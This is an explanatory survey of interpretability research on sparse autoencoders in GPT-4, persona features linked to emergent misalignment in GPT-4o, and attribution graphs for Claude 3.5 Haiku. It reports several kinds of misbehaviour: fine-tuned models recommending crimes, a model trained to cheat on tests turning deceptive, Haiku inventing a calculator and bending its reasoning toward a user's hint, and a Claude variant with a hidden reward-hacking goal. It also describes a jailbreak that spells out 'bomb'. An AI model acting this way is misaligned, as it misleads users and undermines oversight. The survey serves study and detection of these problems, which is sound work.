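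The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, k, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to fix only the average. In a discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of them wrote that they did not know which k makes features easiest to understand, and recommended training several autoencoders with different values. On GPT-2 small, raising k concentrated each feature's effects on fewer output tokens but made features harder to describe with simple patterns of words.

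Low reconstruction error is not enough to settle the choice either. With k = 1 and unlimited features, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but those features would explain nothing.

### Keeping features alive

A feature that is never among the k largest does not affect the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it and it stays dead. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in the team's tests. Two changes solved most of the problem.

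Before training, the researchers set each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder vector, so that the feature initially responds to the same direction it writes.

The second is an extra term in the loss. At each step, the training program takes the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and tries to rebuild it from the strongest dead features (typically 512). It multiplies the error of this attempt by a small number, such as 1/32, and adds the result to the main loss. This pushes dead features toward representing what the live ones miss, and adds about 10% to the computation.

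For GPT-4, the team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens, in passages of 64 tokens. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, expecting it to contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token. Only 7% of the features died, so the autoencoder had more live features than Anthropic's largest, despite having half as many in total.

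| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer studied | middle | five-sixths of the way through |
| Features in the largest autoencoder | 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead | 65% | 7% |
| Live features | about 12 million | about 15 million |

The team did not have enough compute to train this autoencoder until it stopped improving. In smaller runs on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where *n* is the number of features. The compute per token also grows about in proportion to *n*, so doubling the features roughly triples the total compute ($2^{1.65} \approx 3.1$). On this trend, fully training an autoencoder with a billion features would take around 900 times as much compute as fully training one with 16 million. The researchers expected the trend to break at some size, because each feature would otherwise have fewer and fewer examples to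 train on. The largest autoencoders would then need even more compute than the trend predicts.

Adding more features may also not be enough. The team ran smaller autoencoders on GPT-4 with k between 32 and 512 and fitted a formula for the share of variance left unexplained. One term, $e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$, does not depend on the number of features and is about 0.20 for k = 32. If the formula holds far beyond the sizes tested, an autoencoder with 32 active features would leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained, however many features it had in total. Gao and colleagues didn't fully understand this floor, but suspected that part of the activations has little structure, like random noise.

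OpenAI also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture. With the same number of active features per token, larger language models needed more total features to reach the same reconstruction accuracy, and adding features improved accuracy less than it did for smaller ones.

### A tenth of the compute

Unexplained variance is a poor guide to how much the autoencoder's errors affect GPT-4's predictions. To find out, the researchers ran GPT-4 on text, replaced the activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and ran the remaining layers on the result. They then measured how much worse GPT-4 predicted the next token.

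When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The usual measure compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, and on it the autoencoder scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues considered that measure far too lenient, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

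Invented losses show how both figures can describe the same result:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with its real activations | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 with the reconstruction at one layer | 2.18 |
| GPT-4 with that layer set to zero | 12.00 |
| Ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute | 2.18 |

Zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10, while replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.18, so the reconstruction avoids 98.2% of the increase. But 0.18 is also the gap in loss between GPT-4 and a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss can cancel the gains from a large increase in compute.

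The 10% figure expresses the patched model's loss as an equivalent amount of training compute, not the share of GPT-4 that the features explain. The patched model still uses GPT-4's own weights in every layer and differs only in using an imperfect reconstruction of one set of activations. The result is therefore rather discouraging for anyone hoping to replace the whole network with readable parts. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

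### What the features looked like

Some of the GPT-4 features were easy to name, but others were not. Gao and colleagues found features for a single concept in several languages and for technical ideas such as algebraic rings, and OpenAI's announcement showed one for things, especially people, being flawed. OpenAI put 65,536 of the features, about 0.4%, in a public viewer, where Willison found one that seemed to combine divine approval, advice to tell your doctor which medicines you take, and reports sent to the Admiralty. The researchers acknowledged that a large fraction of the passages that activated a typical feature, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single meaning.

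They also warned that features can look clearer than they are. For example, a feature might be active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case where it is active, so an automated test that mainly rewards coverage scores the label highly, even though the feature is inactive in many other places where "stop" appears.

To test labels more strictly, the team had a program write a rule for each GPT-2 feature, using short patterns of tokens. The team then ran GPT-2 with the activations the rules predicted in place of the real ones. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that in the best case this beat a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, but it still lost most of what the autoencoder had captured. Token patterns are a crude way to write rules, and English descriptions might do better,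 but the team found that testing those in the same way would take too much computation.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI said in 2024 that it hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models. The best example came a year later, from studying an unexpected effect of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after further training on code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

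*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) opens with a test of how general the effect was. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on these sets and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Only the sets with wrong answers produced misalignment, and all of them did. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

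To look for the cause, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and then followed four steps:

1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the 44 questions rose after training on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
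2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, adding a multiple of its decoder vector to every token's activation, and graded the answers.
3. They subtracted the same features in the misaligned models to see whether the bad behavior faded, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

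The most powerful feature had the tenth-largest rise in activation. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a persona. The team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its rise in activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

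Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature does increase factual errors. Sarcasm features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong answers, which also gave more absurd replies. A feature for understatement was more active in models trained on subtly wrong answers.

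Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning it on bad car advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic one, because such a character makes the advice more likely and so lowers the loss. The model would then take on the rest of that character's behavior too. A reinforcement learning experiment gave this some support. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it also became misaligned, although the reward was a single number and gave it no example of a malicious character to imitate. Some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

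The toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before the model's misalignment score rose. When the researchers mixed bad training examples with good ones, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests, which passed the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

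A small amount of further training mostly reversed the misalignment. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

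Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They knew what misbehavior to look for, could provoke it with a few dozen questions, and were comparing two models separated by a short, narrow training run. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. Someone reading that list might have spotted the problem. But nobody has shown that such a search would find an unknown fault among the changes made by months of ordinary post-training.

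The result seems to hold beyond OpenAI's models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project in an Anthropic fellowship program, independently found similar features in Llama and Qwen. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that jailbreak, sarcasm and role-play features rose across several models, but that most of the features that changed had no obvious link to alignment. It is harder to establish whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on pretraining text, which suggests that the direction already existed, but it identified the important features by looking at misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before any misaligned model existed, then tested their effects against random directions. This is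 better evidence that the persona is a cause of misalignment and not just a description made afterwards.

### From large changes to likely causes

Comparing two models can miss features that matter, because they may not be the ones that change most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) describes a method that needs only one model. It starts from prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimates how much each feature contributed to each kind of answer.

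The estimate resembles Anthropic's attribution in the Kobe Bryant example, but it covers a whole answer and not one word. For feature *i* at one token of the prompt,

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. Suppose moving one unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss by 0.3, so $g \cdot d_i$ is −0.3, and the activation lies 2 units further along $d_i$ than average. Then δ is 0.6, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. The formula assumes the gradient stays about the same over those 2 units, which is not always true.

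Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the prompt, subtracted the value for a good answer from the value for a bad answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences over many pairs. They used 35 pairs from a model trained on bad health advice and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In each case they steered with the 100 highest-ranked features. Compared with the 100 features whose activation differed most between models, more of these features could change the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

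The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument, and the output tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The researchers had not expected one "provocative" feature to drive both behaviors, which seem unrelated. They did not say which model they studied, so it is unclear how close it was to OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

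*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI companion post by Dupre la Tour, examined the features in GPT-4o that became less active after training on bad advice. The feature that fell most is normally active on instructional writing and, in chats, on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it malicious. Dupre la Tour concluded that these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic and sarcastic personas drive it.

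OpenAI does not appear to have published a study since then that names GPT-5 or a later model as the one it examined internally. In these December 2025 posts, OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade answers and describe features. In November 2025, as VentureBeat reported, the company also presented research on small models built to be readable, with most of the connections between neurons removed. A year later, the front page of OpenAI's alignment research blog listed two posts, one about sampling conversations for safety evaluation and the other an essay on the challenge of keeping AI aligned.

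## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing how single answers are computed

On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explained the method and tested it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and was selling as its lightweight model.

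The Kobe Bryant experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet had identified features behind the answer "Sacramento", but not how they were connected. Sonnet might have inferred the Lakers from Bryant, California from the Lakers, and Sacramento from California. Or each feature might have raised the score of "Sacramento" separately, because these words tend to occur in the same texts. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know which features activated which others.

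### Replacing neurons with features

Tracing how one autoencoder feature affects another is hard because the MLP neurons between them respond to combinations of features. Suppose a neuron adds the strengths of features A and B, subtracts 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. If A has strength 1 and B is absent, the neuron outputs 0. If both have strength 1, it outputs 1. The effect of A therefore depends on B, and one feature may affect another through a very large number of such neurons.

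Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem in 2024 with transcoders. A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder's features replace the layer's neurons, so researchers can trace one feature's effect on another without going through the neurons.

Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder does this for every MLP layer at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's features are

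$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimizes the squared distance between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty on active features. For each feature, the penalty is λ tanh(c‖d‖a), where *a* is the feature's strength, ‖d‖ is the combined length of its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately strong one. This penalty therefore creates less pressure to understate strong features than the one used for the Sonnet autoencoders.

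Letting each feature write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. A model often strengthens the same concept in one layer after another, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature for every repetition. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But it can also hide steps the model takes. Here, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, and the cross-layer version did not.

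The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. Anthropic trained it on about 16 billion tokens, including the kind of data used in fine-tuning, which the Sonnet autoencoders had not been trained on. On average, 235 features were active per token. The normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the transcoder did not capture roughly a fifth of what the MLP layers computed.

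### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original. With 10 million features, it did so on 50% of the tokens tested. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly, as well as those it predicted with more than 80% confidence, which are often too easy to be informative. This is a considerable achievement for a model without MLP neurons, but a replacement that differs from the original this often is a poor guide to it.

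The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. For every token and layer, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes. An error node can influence features, but the researchers cannot tell what it represents or what caused it.

They also hold the attention patterns fixed. An attention layer computes how much each token should draw on each earlier token, then moves information in those proportions. The proportions depend on the activations in a complicated way, but once they are fixed, moving the information takes only multiplication and addition. The researchers also fix the numbers the network uses to rescale its activations.

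After these changes, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match doesn't show whether the transcoder is accurate, because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoder misses.

### From millions of connections to a diagram

The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's threshold, so the input to a feature is a plain sum. For a source *s* and a target *t*,

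$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly its output feeds into the target, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the attention layers. The target is active if its total input $h_t$ exceeds its threshold. In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are the features, input tokens, error nodes and candidate output tokens, and each $A_{s \to t}$ is an edge.

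Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them is 3. A feature for the word "state" adds 1 and an error node adds −1, so the total input to the "Texas" feature is 3. If the threshold is 0.5, the "Texas" feature is active with strength 3. Without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be 0 and the "Texas" feature would be inactive.

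Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the least important ones. It ignores the edges' signs and expresses each edge as a share of the total input to its target. In the example, "Dallas" provides 3 of 5, or 60%, of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" provides 50% of the input to the answer "Austin", and "Dallas" provides another 10% directly, the influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. The program adds up these paths for every node and keeps the nodes with the most influence. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 while losing about 20% of the explained behavior.

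The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group related features by hand into "supernodes". They need to do this because the transcoder splits concepts into very narrow features. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Automatic grouping did not work well enough, so the diagrams in both papers depend on human judgment about which features belong together.

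### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized the answer from a similar sentence, or worked out the state and then that state's capital.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Meanwhile, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it raises the scores of capital names. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the answer. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku appears to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

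To test this, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

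They then swapped the intermediate step. When Oakland replaces Dallas in the sentence, Haiku answers "Sacramento", and the graph contains a group of California features where the Dallas graph has Texas ones. On the Dallas prompt, the researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if Haiku had only memorized the sentence, because the prompt had not changed. Swaps to places that are not U.S. states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin remained in all of these tests, but it was too weak to keep the old answer.

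### Which tests could have failed

The method nearly guarantees some of these results. To inhibit a group, the researchers calculate in advance what the MLP layers in a chosen range would output with the group weakened, then force those values on Haiku while it runs, so its own MLP layers in that range cannot react to the change. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. If the graph has an edge of 3 from "Dallas" to "Texas" and "Texas" lies at the end of the range, removing "Dallas" lowers the input to "Texas" by 3, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues write that such direct effects come "for free".

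The knock-on effects are a real test of the graph. If weakening the Dallas features lowers the Texas features, the graph predicts that this will in turn weaken "say Austin" and change the answer. When those later steps run through layers outside the range, Haiku's own neurons compute them, and they might compensate or do something the transcoder never captured. Lindsey and colleagues consider the effect on the model's actual output the most important evidence. By that standard, the change to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than the weakening of the Texas features.

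The researchers labeled and grouped the features before they ran the interventions, which made it harder to fit the labels to the results. But they typically changed whole groups at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Setting a group to zero often had too little effect, perhaps because the transcoder captures only part of each mechanism, so they also needed unnaturally strong interventions.

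### Planning a rhyme

Haiku writes one token at a time, so a rhyming couplet raises the question of when it chooses the rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the two papers for general readers, explains that the researchers had expected Haiku to write the second line with little forethought and look for a rhyme when it reached the end.

Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. At that token, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

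Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features at the line break and had Haiku write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they turned on a feature for "green" from another poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them led Haiku to choose a different word that fitted "habit".

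In 25 randomly chosen poems, the team turned on features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Without this intervention, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have had no feature for the word, or Haiku may not have planned ahead. Anthropic later reproduced the rhyme result on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

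### Adding 36 and 59

Most features are hard to describe exactly because nobody can list every text that might activate them. For addition, however, Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active, which gave them a complete description of every feature on that task.

To compute 36 + 59, Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works out only the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

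The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of memorized sums. Haiku needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A single feature that directly detected digits summing to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the combined inputs for those two sums equal the combined inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same digits appear in the same positions. If both correct sums exceed the threshold, at least one of the wrong ones must too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular pairs of digits.

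When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was 8, as it would be if Haiku had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the second number's 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91, so this explanation is not exact.

The table entry was also active in texts that contain no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count the years since 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 helped Haiku predict that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

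When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave an explanation that didn't match the computation it had used. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. In training, it learned to add and, separately, to explain addition the way people do.

The addition example also showed how unreliable the labels can be. From example texts alone, the researchers had thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They noticed the error only because they could test every case, and they expected to make worse mistakes in areas where they cannot, such as refusals.

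### Known and unknown names

When the prompt is not formatted as a conversation, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a guess about a person it knows nothing about. As an assistant, it replies that it cannot find a record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to find out what stops it from guessing.

Anthropic researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that the conversation format alone activates, so declining appears to be Haiku's default. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people and questions with known answers suppress this group, and it answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the group when the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as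 chess. When they inhibited those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered as if it were unsure.

The same mechanism may explain a naturally occurring mistake. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognized his name, although it did not know the answer. Strongly inhibiting these features made Haiku decline to answer.

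The graph explains this case less well than the Dallas example. Turning on the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline to say which sport Jordan plays, and the interventions that worked needed strengths far above the normal ones. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Another limitation is that an attribution graph contains only active features, while the answer to the Jordan question depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. The researchers found those features by comparing two prompts, which they did only because they already suspected that the comparison would matter.

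### Working backward from a hint

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, with one that needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly.

In the square root problem, Haiku's written steps matched the graph, which showed it finding the square root of 64. In the cosine problem, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

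In another version of the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find the cosine and then multiply it by 5. The graph showed that it worked backward from the user's answer to a cosine that would produce it. Features for 4 and for dividing by 5 led to 0.8, which Haiku then presented as the cosine. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8.

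The researchers could also test the graph without changing any features. If Haiku was relying on the hint, a different hint should produce a different cosine. When they varied the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning reached the new answer each time. In the square root problem, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. The graph did not show why Haiku paid attention to the hint, because the method does not trace how attention patterns arise.

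### A model with a hidden goal

Sam Marks and other researchers had trained a variant of Claude with a fault for others to find. Its hidden goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it invented documents about an Oxford study of these biases. The biases included preferences for chocolate in recipes and for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. It also began to act on biases that this training had never rewarded, including the one about poems.

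For this model, Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate transcoder with 10 million features, using ordinary text and the invented documents but no conversations. One feature was active almost exclusively on passages about the study and its biases. Yet when they gave the model 100 short questions in conversation format, the feature was active for all 100. Without that format, it was active for only one, a request for a poem. Fine-tuning had apparently linked the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant character, whatever the conversation was about.

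Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability that the model would begin the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. After a list of law schools, the model normally told the user to call 911 about crimes (42% of samples) or to vote (56%), and suppressing the features reduced these shares to 6% and 0%. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but with the features suppressed, it answered "vegetables". Most of the push toward chocolate came from a direct habit that did not involve the bias features, so a search for the goal would have missed part of the cause.

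The researchers knew what they were looking for, and the transcoder had been trained on documents that described the goal in detail. No such documents would exist for a goal that emerged by accident. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that using their current methods and finding nothing wrong would justify only "a very modest update" toward thinking a model safe.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms. The cases show that Haiku can compute in these ways, but not how often it does.

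Many failures of attribution graphs come from holding attention patterns fixed. For example, Haiku correctly answers "(B)" when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)" when that option is right, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because the choice happened in the attention patterns.

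A jailbreak experiment shows that ignoring changes in attention can reverse a conclusion. The prompt got Haiku to spell out the word "bomb" from the initials of other words and begin giving instructions, and Haiku objected only when it started a new sentence. The researchers switched off the features that mark the start of a sentence. Haiku mostly refused at once when attention was held fixed, but it kept complying when attention could change too.

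Error nodes also limited the tracing. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious code, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

A graph can also give the right output through the wrong steps. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The gap widened considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of ablating it. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens over a few layers, but a poor one over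 many. Agreement for Haiku might well be lower, since its transcoder had a larger reconstruction error than the 18-layer model's (21.7% against 11.5%).

The work is also slow. Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours of human effort for each prompt of a few dozen words, while modern models write thousands of words of reasoning. Goodfire has since built its own replacement models for *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organizations also published replications and extensions of attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

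### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published seven months later, is the most detailed study of a single skill in Haiku. It examines how the model predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line length, such as old emails or source code. Haiku receives text as tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains. To predict a line break, it has to count the characters since the previous break, infer the maximum length from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

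In the main example, the maximum line length was 50 characters. Haiku had written 42, and "aluminum." with its leading space needed ten more, so it predicted a line break with a probability of 0.79. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism by training probes and swapping activations, without looking at features, but made little progress because they were searching for the wrong quantities. They then found from an attribution graph that Haiku uses the length of the previous line, the position in the current line, the number of characters remaining and the planned next word. For this study, they used a different tool, a crosscoder with 10 million features, and added a way to trace attention.

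Ten features represent the position in the line. Each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges overlap and get wider further along the line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve that is almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features act as markers along that curve. The "manifold" in the paper's title is a continuous shape like this curve.

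Representing counts along a curve lets an attention head detect when a position nearly matches a line length. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that determines how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of two vectors, one computed from each token. If counts lay along a straight line, the dot product of a position and a line length would keep growing as the position increased, as in ordinary multiplication, and would not show when the two nearly match.

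If the counts were placed around a circle, two degrees apart, position 42 would be at 84 degrees and a line length of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotates every position by 16 degrees would move 42 onto 50, where the dot product is largest. The same rotation moves 72 onto 80, so one head can detect that about eight characters are left for any line length. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do something similar on the real, more complicated curve. Several heads work together with different rotations, because a single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

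Late in the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at separating the two, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The character count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. Each head makes a rough estimate by multiplying a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads across the two layers account for 97%.

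The interventions are more precise than those in the March papers. Removing the six dimensions at one early layer made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. Replacing the part of the activations that represents a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

The researchers also used what they had learned to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the last line break, but in files that record changes to code, they also attend to the symbol "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the aluminum example, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried disrupted the prediction only moderately, and the few that disrupted it seriously came mostly from code.

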